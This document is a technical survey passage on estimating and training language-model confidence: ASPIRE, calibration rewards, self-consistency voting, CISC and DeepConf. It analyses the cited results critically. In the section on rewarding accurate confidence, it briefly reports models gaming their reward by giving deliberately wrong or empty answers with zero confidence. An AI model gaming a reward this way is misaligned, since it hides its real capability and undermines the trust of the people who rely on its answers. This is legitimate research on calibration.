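Both stages use soft prompt tuning. The model turns each token of an ordinary prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. A soft prompt consists of vectors instead of words, and training adjusts those vectors directly. ASPIRE uses 50 vectors per prompt. For OPT-2.7B, this means training adjusts 128,000 numbers per prompt while the model's own 2.7 billion parameters stay frozen.

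The first soft prompt, A, goes before the question and teaches the model the task. For a reference answer y with n tokens, the loss is the average negative log-probability per token:

L_answer = −(1/n) × Σ log p(yₜ | A, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over the n tokens.

This stage raised OPT-2.7B's accuracy from 60.7% to 80.5% on CoQA and from 21.4% to 29.2% on TriviaQA.

The tuned model then answers every training question using beam search with ten beams, and ASPIRE keeps all ten answers. It labels an answer "correct" if its Rouge-L score against the reference answer exceeds 0.9, and "wrong" otherwise.

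The second soft prompt, B, goes after the answer and teaches the model to predict the label:

L_judge = average of −log p("correct" | A, x, ŷ, B) over the right answers + average of −log p("wrong" | A, x, ŷ, B) over the wrong answers.

The right answers are the reference and up to two of the most probable beams labelled correct. The wrong answers are up to ten of the most probable beams labelled wrong. If no beam is labelled wrong, the method uses a default wrong answer, such as the empty string.

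Training B cannot change the answers, because A is already frozen and B comes after the answer. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and any change in AUROC comes from the score.

For a new question, beam search with five beams finds the returned answer ŷ. The learned self-evaluation score is

s(ŷ) = p("correct") / (p("correct") + p("wrong")),

and the final confidence score combines it with the answer's normalised probability:

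g(x) = (1 − α) × log p_norm(ŷ | x) + α × log s(ŷ).

The default α is 0.25. If "Vitamin C" has probability 0.40 and a self-evaluation score of 0.2, then g is −1.09. If an answer to another question has probability 0.35 and a self-evaluation score of 0.9, its g is −0.81, so it ranks higher despite its lower probability.

### Why the wrong answers should be likely ones

The first stage raises the probability of the reference answer but doesn't directly target any particular wrong answer. After tuning, the model may still give a high probability to a wrong answer such as "Vitamin C". The system is likely to return such errors, and their probability does little to distinguish them from correct answers.

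Training on improbable wrong answers would help the judge much less than training on likely ones. If the question is which vitamin helps blood clot, the judge could reject "a bicycle" because it isn't a vitamin, but that same test would accept "Vitamin C". To tell "Vitamin C" from "Vitamin K", the judge has to use what the model has learned about blood clotting. Beam search also produces the answers the judge will evaluate later, so using it in training makes the two sets of answers similar.

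ASPIRE's labels are less reliable than the answers. "K" would score too low on Rouge-L to pass when the reference is "Vitamin K", so ASPIRE would train the judge to call a right answer wrong. Chen and colleagues chose the strict threshold to avoid labelling wrong answers as right. When they checked ten answers to each of 50 training questions from every dataset, no wrong answer passed. Separately, they labelled 200 answers per dataset that partly overlapped with the reference. Of those that a threshold of 0.9 would mark wrong, 19% to 30% were right.

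### Results on fixed answers

The table shows AUROC in per cent for the tuned OPT-2.7B, with every score applied to the same answers:

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 74.23 | 81.74 | 75.72 |
| Entropy over strings, ten draws | 72.87 | 82.19 | 75.58 |
| Semantic entropy, ten draws | 74.61 | 81.55 | 76.53 |
| P(True), untrained | 51.01 | 56.27 | 49.48 |
| ASPIRE | 80.25 | 84.44 | 82.60 |

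ASPIRE's AUROC was higher than the best alternative's by 5.6 points on CoQA, 2.3 on TriviaQA and 6.1 on SQuAD. AUACC rose less, for example from 91.23% to 92.63% on CoQA, where the tuned model already answered four in five questions correctly. ASPIRE also had the highest AUROC for the other five tuned models, which were two smaller OPT models and three sizes of GPT-2.

Part of ASPIRE's advantage may come from how answers are graded. ASPIRE is trained on Rouge-L labels, and Rouge-L also grades the test answers, so ASPIRE can learn to predict Rouge-L's mistakes as well as which answers are correct. The other scores can't benefit in this way. A likely example in the paper is a question about who directed the CIA from 1976 to 1981. The reference answer is "George Bush", and the paper lists the model's answer, "George H W Bush", as wrong. ASPIRE gave this answer a lower score than any of the correct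 examples shown beside it, which the evaluation counts as a success. Regrading the answers with human or language-model judges would show how much of the gain depends on using Rouge-L for both training and testing.

The mixing weight α matters a great deal. These are the AUROCs for OPT-2.7B:

| α | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (probability only) | 74.23 | 81.74 | 75.72 |
| 0.25 | 80.25 | 84.44 | 82.60 |
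| 0.5 | 80.18 | 84.33 | 82.16 |
| 0.75 | 78.37 | 81.52 | 80.98 |
| 1 (self-evaluation only) | 76.08 | 76.39 | 79.48 |

On CoQA and SQuAD, the learned judgement alone did better than the answer's probability. On TriviaQA it did five points worse, but adding some of it to the probability still helped, so the two scores evidently contain different information.

The structure of the training data may explain this. Every question has at least one right answer and one wrong one, and the two averages in the loss count equally. The judge therefore has to learn which answers to a given question are better, and learning which questions are hard doesn't reduce its loss. AUROC, however, compares answers to different questions, so knowing that a question is hard helps. The answer's probability carries some of that information, because it tends to be low when the model spreads its probability over several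 answers. The equal weighting also means that s is not trained to match the actual chance that an answer is right.

### Cost and training data

Once trained, ASPIRE takes little extra computation to run. Software can reuse the model's earlier processing of the question and answer, and the self-evaluation score takes one more pass through the model. Semantic entropy with ten draws requires ten more answers, or about fifty extra tokens if each answer is five tokens long.

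Most of the computation happens before the second training stage. The default training set has 50,000 questions, so beam search has to produce 500,000 answers first. Each step of the second stage processes three answers, compared with one in the first, although Chen and colleagues describe the two stages as equally complex.

With fewer questions, the gain shrinks or disappears. AUROC on CoQA was 67.01 with 1,000 training questions, 73.72 with 2,000, 74.58 with 5,000 and 78.29 with 10,000. The paper highlights that 2,000 questions are enough to beat the untuned model's best score of 70.96. But a developer with 50,000 questions could get 74.23 from perplexity by running only the first stage, so that figure is the right baseline for the second stage.

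### Beams against random draws as training examples

Chen and colleagues also replaced the ten beams in the training data with ten random draws at three temperatures. The returned answers came from five-beam search throughout, so this experiment concerns only the examples from which the judge learns. The table shows AUROC:

| Source of training answers | OPT-2.7B, CoQA | OPT-2.7B, TriviaQA | OPT-2.7B, SQuAD | GPT2-XL, CoQA | GPT2-XL, TriviaQA | GPT2-XL, SQuAD |
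|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws, T = 0.1 | 77.96 | 84.28 | 80.52 | 74.22 | 80.67 | 77.56 |
| Random draws, T = 1 | 79.86 | 84.29 | 82.08 | 76.15 | 81.41 | 78.71 |
| Random draws, T = 2 | 77.91 | 82.40 | 80.42 | 72.96 | 80.14 | 76.98 |
| Beam search | 80.25 | 84.44 | 82.60 | 78.32 | 83.23 | 78.35 |

Draws at T = 1 did better than draws at either extreme in all six columns, though on TriviaQA with OPT-2.7B the lead over T = 0.1 was only 0.01. At a low temperature, the draws can all be identical. On the vitamin question at T = 0.1, "Vitamin C" has a probability of about 0.95, so all ten draws are "Vitamin C" 57% of the time. The judge is still trained on that answer, which is the most important wrong one, and the reference supplies a right one. Repetition does more harm on questions the model usually gets right, because all ten draws may be the same right answer. The only wrong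 example is then the empty string, which teaches the judge almost nothing.

At a temperature of 2, many of the wrong answers are so improbable that telling them apart from the reference answer is too easy to be useful.

The evidence that beam search works better than sampling at T = 1 is much weaker. For OPT-2.7B, AUROC was 0.15 to 0.52 points higher with beam search. For GPT2-XL, it was about two points higher on CoQA and TriviaQA but 0.36 points lower on SQuAD. Sampling at T = 1 also gave a slightly higher AUACC for OPT-2.7B on TriviaQA (55.15% against 55.06%). The table has no error margins, but with 6,000 to 8,000 test questions, the standard error of one AUROC near 80% is roughly half a point. Comparing scores on the same answers removes some of that noise, but a second training run could produce a somewhat different judge.

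The settings may also slightly favour beam search. Chen and colleagues chose α and the other settings on TriviaQA validation questions with OPT-2.7B, using beam search as the default source of answers. They don't report choosing a new α for each temperature. Their results support their conclusion that developers can use either beam search or random draws at T = 1. The judge needs a varied set of likely answers.

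The experiment tests no temperatures between T = 0.1 and T = 1, where many sampling-based scores work best. It also doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of probability, because ten draws at T = 1 contain fewer different answers than ten beams do. Drawing until there are ten different answers would make the comparison fairer. The models are also old and small. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and OPT from 2022, and the largest model Chen and colleagues tuned has 2.7 billion parameters.

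### Training the same parameters to answer and to judge

Most later methods train the model to produce an answer and a confidence together, instead of keeping its answers fixed as ASPIRE does. Training on wrong examples can therefore make the model's answers less accurate. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 answers per question and counted how often each one appeared. They used graded questions to convert these frequencies into probabilities of being right, sorted the probabilities into five levels, and trained the model to add a phrase such as "high confidence" to its answer.

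Training on a wrong answer marked "very low confidence" teaches the model something about confidence, but it also teaches the model to write that wrong answer. Hager and colleagues measured the effect on a T5 model that had not seen the questions before:

| Wrong answers allowed per question | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.723 | 52.9% |
| 1 | 0.737 | 48.6% |
| 2 | 0.751 | 44.9% |
| 3 | 0.757 | 44.7% |

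The trade-off was much weaker for FLAN-T5, a related model that had already been trained on the same questions. Hager and colleagues recommend using few wrong answers, and their main experiments allow at most one per question. ASPIRE can use ten because its second prompt does not affect the answer.

On Llama 3.2 3B, Hager and colleagues' method reached an AUROC of 0.784 on SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations, compared with 0.601 for a score that groups 20 random draws by meaning. For Ministral 8B the difference was smaller, 0.632 against 0.603. The two methods returned different answers, so their AUROCs are based on different sets of errors. Hager and colleagues also varied the number of draws used to make the labels. Using too few seriously hurt performance, but the benefit of adding more levelled off, and they settled on 1,000 per question for the T5 models.

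A developer without reference answers can use agreement as the label. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, sampled several answers per question and asked the model whether each was correct, as P(True) does. The training target for an answer was its share of the total P(True):

target(y) = (sum of P(True) over draws that give y) / (sum of P(True) over all draws).

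Suppose ten draws give vitamin C four times with a P(True) of 0.8 each, vitamin K five times with 0.9 each, and vitamin D once with 0.3. The P(True) values across all ten draws add up to 8.0, so the target is 0.40 for vitamin C and 0.56 for vitamin K. If the model gave vitamin C in every draw, the target for vitamin C would be 1, and training would reinforce the error.

Huang and colleagues tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on six sets of reasoning questions. ECE fell in all 18 combinations of model and question set. AUROC rose in 13 and fell in five, once from 0.789 to 0.661, so better calibration didn't always come with better separation of right answers from wrong ones.

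Their method also adjusts the sampling temperature at each token according to the entropy of the model's prediction. Without this adjustment, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE rose from 8.6% to 9.1% on mathematics questions and from 9.7% to 10.4% on a counting task, while accuracy fell by 0.9 and 3.0 points. This agrees with ASPIRE's result that the way training answers are sampled matters, but the effect on calibration is small and the comparison doesn't include AUROC.

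### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning is another way to train a model's confidence. The model samples several responses to a question, a program gives each a reward, and training raises the probability of the responses with higher rewards. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the stated confidence, so it does not encourage the model to report doubt.

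Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Answering "Vitamin C" with a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, and with 0.4 it earns −0.16. Answering "Vitamin K" with 0.5 earns 0.75.

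It might seem that a model could do well under this reward by giving answers that are certainly wrong with a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues prove that it can't. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p².

This always increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

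The logarithmic score is also proper, but it lacks this guarantee. A model that honestly reports confidence p has an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is between 0 and about 0.65. In that range, the model earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. In a guessing game designed to keep the model uncertain, the version trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. This didn't happen on HotpotQA, where the logarithmic version was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

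Training used 32 random responses per question at a temperature of 0.7, and testing used a temperature of 0. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B trained on HotpotQA, with the last column averaged over six other question sets:

| Training and score | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
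| Usual reward, answer's token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Usual reward, separate trained classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Brier reward, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The Brier reward greatly improved calibration. On HotpotQA, however, the average probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better and needed no extra training. The Brier reward was clearly better at this only on other question sets. After training on mathematics, the separate classifier had the higher AUROC on mathematics problems, 0.78 against 0.67. Of these methods, the classifier is the closest to ASPIRE because it learns from the model's own graded answers without changing them, but it is a second model with 7 billion parameters.

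Damani and colleagues also took a model already trained for accuracy and rewarded it only for calibration. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its Brier score was perfect but its accuracy was zero. When they applied the training only to the text after the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but AUROC was just 0.53.

*RL-ARC* (2026), one of the successors to this method, keeps the Brier score and adds a confidence estimate for the reasoning. It is meant to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

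A reward can also target the ranking directly. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for selective prediction. Their method pools the sampled answers to all the questions in a batch and ranks them from lowest to highest confidence. The answer at rank r out of N gets a weight of

1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1).

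The reward equals this weight if the answer is right and the negative of this weight if it is wrong. In the six-answer example used earlier for AUROC, the right answer with confidence 0.9 gets a reward of 2.45, the wrong one at 0.7 gets −0.95 and the wrong one at 0.2 gets −0.17. Squaring every confidence would not change these rewards. Luo and colleagues report that this reward gives a substantially better trade-off between errors and coverage than the Brier reward, on both familiar and new tasks.

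### Changing the distribution of answers

Training can also make agreement among sampled answers a better score for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the model samples eight answers per question. A right answer earns a bonus equal to the share of the other seven that agree with it, and a wrong answer earns the share that disagree. Suppose the right answer is vitamin K, and the model answers vitamin K four times, vitamin C three times and vitamin D once. Each vitamin K answer earns 0.43, each vitamin C answer 0.71 and the vitamin D answer 1. The wrong answers get larger bonuses here, so the method also needs the usual reward for being right.

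Training raised the AUROC of semantic entropy, averaged over four question sets, from 0.747 to 0.834 for a Llama model, from 0.788 to 0.868 for Qwen and from 0.743 to 0.805 for Mistral. Models that Yu and colleagues trained with the Brier reward reached only 0.675 to 0.703, but those figures are for stated confidence. Semantic entropy did better than that even on the untrained models, so much of the difference comes from the choice of score. The new method also still requires sampling several answers to each question after training.

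Training on sampled answers can distort confidence if the sampling doesn't follow the model's own probabilities. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trained Qwen 3 1.7B on its own answers for five rounds. Accuracy and the overall separation between right and wrong answers hardly changed, but confidence rose and the most confident answers became less reliable.

In theory, this needn't happen, because the adjustments cancel out on average if the samples follow the model's probabilities exactly. Most of the drift came from training on each answer twice, since after the first pass the model has already moved toward those answers. The rest came from top-p sampling. On the vitamin question, top-p with p = 0.8 returns "Vitamin C" 44% of the time, so a model trained to match those samples would raise that answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.44 without learning anything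 about vitamins. When Sumit and colleagues removed both causes, the entropy of the generated answers stayed flat.

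## Long answers and chains of reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before giving an answer of one or two words. This text, called a chain of thought, causes problems for scores designed for short answers. Two random draws almost never produce the same chain, even when they reach the same answer. Sequence probability reflects wording and length more than the answer. For example, restating the question in twenty extra tokens, each with probability 0.9, would make a chain about eight times less probable without changing the reasoning. Beam search doesn't help much, because the top beams in multi-step reasoning tend to be near-copies of each other.

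What matters is the total probability of a final answer a over every chain r that could lead to it:

p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r), summed over every chain r.

A model can reach the same answer through far too many chains of reasoning to add up their probabilities, but sampling gives an estimate of the total. A program extracts the final answer from each sampled chain, discards the reasoning and counts how often each answer appears.

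The probability of the answer after a single chain is a poor substitute for this sum. Suppose 60% of a model's chains on the vitamin question end with vitamin K and 40% with vitamin C, and by the end of each chain the model gives that chain's answer a probability of 0.99. Either answer then looks almost certain, although the model reaches vitamin K only about 60% of the time.

### Voting over chains

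Self-consistency means sampling several chains of reasoning and returning the most common final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains per question and took the text after "The answer is" as each chain's vote. On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% with one greedy chain to 74.4%.

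They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its chain. Normalised probability gave 74.1%, about the same as a plain vote, and raw probability only 59.9%. To see why, suppose two 500-token chains have normalised probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89. Their normalised weights are nearly equal, so the result is close to a plain vote. But the first chain's raw probability is about 270 times the second's, so one chain can outvote hundreds of others because of small differences in wording.

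Beams were a worse source of votes than random draws. The table shows accuracy for UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, on AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) and MultiArith (arithmetic word problems):

| Method | AQuA, 5 chains | AQuA, 10 chains | MultiArith, 5 chains | MultiArith, 10 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top beam only | 19.3% | 16.1% | 12.0% | 11.3% |
| Vote over beams | 19.8% | 21.2% | 11.8% | 11.4% |
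| Vote over random draws | 24.9% | 25.3% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower diversity of beams. The evidence is weak, however, because UL2 could barely do these tasks (guessing would get 20% on AQuA, which has five options per question) and the differences on MultiArith are about the size of the reported error margins.

The vote also provides a confidence score. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that the share of chains agreeing with the returned answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (2025) compares three ways to turn the votes into a score: the winner's share, the entropy of the votes, and the gap between the two most common answers. These scores can rank the same questions differently. If ten votes split 5–4–1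 on one question and 5–1–1–1–1–1 on another, the winner's share is 0.5 for both. The first answer is more certain by entropy (0.94 nats against 1.50, where lower means more certain), but the second is more certain by the gap (0.4 against 0.1).

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested how well the entropy of votes separates right answers from wrong ones in commercial models. They drew five replies per prompt at T = 0.7 and returned the most common answer. AUROC was 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.750 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.793 for GPT-4o mini and 0.643 for GPT-4o. The 95% interval for GPT-4o is wide, from 0.514 to 0.768, because the model made few errors on the 130 prompts.

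Those averages are probably too favourable. Thirty of the prompts ask for output in a certain form, such as a list of exactly three items. On these prompts, the score groups the replies by whether they pass the same test that decides correctness, so it uses the grades it is meant to predict, and its AUROC was 0.963. AUROC was 0.680 on the mathematics questions and 0.656 on the multiple-choice questions, where the score uses only the answers.

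### Weighting votes by the model's own judgement

A plain vote gives a chain with an obvious mistake as much influence as a sound one. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, let the model rate each chain before the vote. Their method, CISC (confidence-informed self-consistency), works as follows:

1. The model samples m chains, each ending in an answer.
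2. A short prompt after each chain asks the model to rate it, which gives a confidence cᵢ. This can be P(True).
3. A softmax converts the ratings into weights, wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σ exp(cⱼ/T), summed over all m chains.
4. The system returns the answer whose chains have the largest total weight.

The temperature T in this formula controls how strongly the ratings affect the vote and has no effect on sampling. Suppose three chains answer vitamin C, each with a P(True) of 0.7, and two answer vitamin K, each with 0.9. Vitamin C wins a plain vote by 3 to 2. It also wins if P(True) is the weight, by 2.1 to 1.8. With a softmax at T = 0.2, each vote for vitamin K counts 2.7 times as much as a vote for vitamin C, and vitamin K wins with 64% of the weight.

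Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two broader sets of reasoning questions. The table compares four kinds of rating. "Right chain rated higher" is the share of pairs, one right chain and one wrong chain for the same question, in which the right one has the higher rating:

| Rating | ECE after rescaling | Right chain rated higher | Chains a plain vote needs to match ten weighted ones |
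|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Normalised probability of the chain | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

Ten chains weighted by P(True) did as well as 18.6 unweighted ones, a 46% reduction in the number of chains. Without the softmax, the reduction was only 32%. P(True) values for different chains tend to be close together, and a low softmax temperature T magnifies the small differences. The rating adds only about 20 prompt tokens and one output token.

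CISC's gain in accuracy is much smaller than its saving in chains. With ten chains each, CISC was on average 1.1% more accurate than a plain vote in relative terms, which would raise an accuracy of 70% to about 70.8%. Adding chains to a plain vote soon brings little improvement, so a plain vote needs many more chains to close even a small gap.

### Choosing an answer and ranking questions

The best-calibrated rating in the table was the least useful for voting. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that gets 95% of easy questions right and 5% of hard ones. If every answer to an easy question gets a score of 0.95 and every answer to a hard one gets 0.05, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but they can't help choose between two answers to the same question. If half of the questions are easy, the scores also have an AUROC of 0.95, so they would be excellent for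 selective prediction.

Conversely, a score can identify the best answer to each question without showing whether that answer is right. Suppose it gives 0.9 to the best sampled answer to each question and 0.1 to the others. The system always returns the best answer, but its confidence is 0.9 every time, so it can't tell when all the sampled answers were wrong.

CISC's softmax has some of this second weakness. In the vitamin example, lowering every P(True) by 0.6 would give 0.1 for the vitamin C chains and 0.3 for the vitamin K chains. Vitamin K would still win with 64% of the weight, even though the model would rate every chain as probably wrong. A system that can decline to answer should therefore also use the original ratings, such as the average P(True) of the winning chains. Taubenfeld and colleagues measured CISC's accuracy on all questions, with no option to decline.

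Their measure, which pairs right chains with wrong ones from the same question, also gives most weight to questions the model gets right about half the time. With 30 chains per question, 15 right and 15 wrong make 225 pairs, while one right and 29 wrong make only 29. A rating could therefore score well on this measure and still fail on the hardest questions.

### Finding the weak part of a chain

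Averaging confidence over a long chain can hide a short lapse. If a chain of 20,000 tokens has a confidence of 10 throughout, apart from a stretch of 2,000 tokens at 5, its average is still 9.5. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced a method called DeepConf that looks for such stretches. It measures confidence at each token position i from the k most probable tokens:

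Cᵢ = −(1/k) × Σ log pᵢ(v), summed over the k most probable tokens v.

A higher value indicates more confidence, despite the minus sign, because when one token dominates, the others have very low probabilities. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01 give 2.36, while 0.50 and 0.40 give 0.80.

DeepConf then averages this value over a sliding window of tokens, usually 2,048. A chain's score can be its lowest window average, the average of its lowest 10% of windows, or its tail confidence, which is the average over its last 2,048 tokens. DeepConf keeps only the highest-scoring chains and takes a weighted vote among them.

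The table shows accuracy with 512 chains per problem on three mathematics competitions from 2025. DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen 3 model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1:

| Model and competition | One chain | Plain vote | Vote weighted by average confidence | Top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 76.9% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
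| Qwen 3 32B, AIME | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B, BRUMO | 78.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting by average confidence made almost no difference, just as weighting by normalised probability had made none for PaLM. Most of the gain came from discarding chains. Keeping only the 10% of chains with the highest tail confidence beat a plain vote in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and question set and did worse in the other three. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to the model's overconfidence on problems it gets wrong, and suggest keeping 90% of the chains as a safer option.

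These competitions have few problems. AIME 2025 has 30, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% amounts to about one problem. The results are averages of 64 runs, but every run draws from the same 4,096 chains per problem, so the averaging doesn't show how well the method would do on other problems.

A second version saves computation by stopping weak chains early. For each problem, the model first completes 16 chains. The strictest setting uses the most confident 10% of these, one or two chains, to set a minimum confidence. The system abandons any new chain whose current window falls below that minimum, and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. This version used 44–85% fewer tokens than voting over 512 complete chains, while accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +7.8 points. Some of the saving comes from the 95% rule, which a plain vote could use too.

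The window has to suit the length of the chains. A 2,048-token window covers the whole of any shorter chain, so the local score becomes an average over the whole chain. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) therefore uses 64-token windows when applying DeepConf to shorter problems.

Fu and colleagues use the winner's share of the vote to decide when to stop sampling. This share could also serve as a confidence score, but its meaning changes when only the most confident chains are kept. If 60% of all chains give an answer and 95% of the most confident tenth do, keeping only that tenth raises the share from 0.60 to 0.95. Testing whether the filtered share is better at separating right answers from wrong ones requires comparing it with graded answers, because accuracy over all problems doesn't measure that separation.

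### Temperature on hard problems

Filtering by confidence assumes that a model is more confident in its correct chains. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) found that this holds mainly for easier problems. The study sampled 1,024 chains per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy chain, from four Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. To compare temperatures fairly, it computed entropy from the model's probabilities before temperature scaling.

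On an easy competition problem at temperature 1, right chains had clearly lower average entropy than wrong ones. On a hard problem, where only two of the 1,024 chains were right, those two did not have consistently low entropy. Averages over the whole test set don't show this difference between problems because most of the right chains come from easy ones. Even on easier problems, right chains had higher entropy than wrong ones at low temperatures.

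For selective prediction, failing to recognise two right chains out of 1,024 may not matter much, since a system with so few right chains should usually decline to answer. It matters more if filtering leaves a few high-confidence wrong chains that reach the same answer.

Wu and colleagues also found that models solved different hard problems at different temperatures. With Qwen 3 4B on AIME 2025, at least one chain was right on 60.0% of problems at T = 0.6, and on 73.3% when they combined the chains from all temperatures. In one case, two of 1,024 chains were right at T = 0.7 and none at T = 0.9. This case is weak evidence, because even with a true success rate of 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a run of 1,024 chains would still contain no right answer about 14% of the time.

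A more convincing test used 13,312 chains per problem at T = 0.7, slightly more than the runs at all the temperatures had used in total. After GPT-5 checked the reasoning to exclude lucky guesses, these chains had solved no more problems than 1,024 chains had. Spreading the chains over several temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems. However, a right chain among thousands is useful only if something can identify it. The average accuracy of a single chain hardly changed with temperature.

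Wu and colleagues stop sampling a question when at least 80% of the chains at each temperature give the same answer and that answer is the same across all temperatures. Together with leaving out the lowest temperatures, this rule cut computation by 25–54% on AIME and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, without losing any solved problems. But on a test of social reasoning, the share of questions with at least one right answer fell from 55.0% to 42.0% for Qwen 3 1.7B. The small model probably gave the same wrong answer at every temperature on some questions, so sampling stopped before a right one appeared.

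Another approach tracks the model's uncertainty along a single chain. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B write one chain at T = 0.1, then cut it off after each step and sampled five completions from each cut. The entropy of the five final answers measures the model's uncertainty at that step. Zhao calls a chain monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

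On 300 GSM8K problems, steady chains were right 68.8% of the time and unsteady ones 46.8%. The total drop in entropy from start to finish did not predict correctness, because some wrong chains quickly settled on a wrong answer. The gap in accuracy between steady and unsteady chains varied with the temperature of the completions:

| Temperature of the completions | Steady chains right | Unsteady chains right | Gap in points |
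|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70.3% | 47.3% | 23.1 |
| 0.5 | 68.9% | 52.3% | 16.6 |
| 0.7 | 68.8% | 46.9% | 21.9 |
| 1.0 | 68.7% | 54.2% | 14.4 |

The variation follows no clear trend and could be noise, since the gap at T = 0.7 has a 95% interval from 9.5 to 34.3 points. Three further runs with different random seeds gave an average gap of only 9.1 points. On all 1,319 GSM8K problems, the gap was 11.5 points, but overall accuracy was about 90%, compared with 63% on the 300 problems. A random sample of 300 can't differ that much from the full set by chance, so the two runs must have differed in some other way.

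Voting over three complete chains was at least as useful as Zhao's steadiness score and used fewer tokens, about 830 per problem instead of 1,500. When each system answered 73.7% of the 300 problems, accuracy was 70.6% using agreement among the chains and 68.8% using steadiness. Part of that lead comes from better answers, because voting also raised accuracy on all 300 problems from 63.0% to 66.0%. Relative to these baselines, steadiness gained 5.8 points and voting gained 4.6, so steadiness may separate right answers from wrong ones as well as agreement does.

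### Branching on the first token

Beam search over whole chains fills the beam with chains that differ only slightly in wording, and random samples can repeat the same bad start. To get more varied chains, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, take the ten most probable first tokens and continue each one with greedy decoding.

They asked PaLM 2 Large whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, without requesting any reasoning. Greedy decoding wrongly answered "odd". Another first token led to "1964, an even year", because the model had recalled the date before judging it. To choose among the ten results, Wang and Zhou average the gap between the two most probable tokens at each position in the final answer:

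Δ = (1/n) × Σ (p(most probable token) − p(second most probable token)), summed over the n tokens of the answer.

The gap was 0.117 for the greedy answer and 0.949 for the one that began with the date. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for two models that had only gone through pretraining:

| Method | Mistral 7B | PaLM 2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Vote over ten random draws | 12.9% | 40.6% |
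| Ten first tokens, largest gap | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Asked to reason: vote over ten random draws | 39.4% | 85.3% |
| Asked to reason: ten first tokens, largest gap | 40.2% | 78.6% |
| Asked to reason: ten first tokens, gaps added up for each answer | 48.4% | 87.0% |

Mistral got only 6.7% with beam search of width ten. Branching helps less when the prompt includes an instruction to reason, and today's reasoning models reason without one. For PaLM 2, the last row is only 1.7 points above ordinary voting.

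The gap is a better sign that the model reasoned than that it reasoned correctly. Among the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the answers with the largest gap followed a chain of thought, but only 72% were right. Once the model has worked out a number in its chain of thought, it usually repeats that number with high probability, even if the arithmetic was wrong. Wang and Zhou use the gap to choose between answers to the same question, and don't test whether it can rank answers to different questions by how likely they are to be right.

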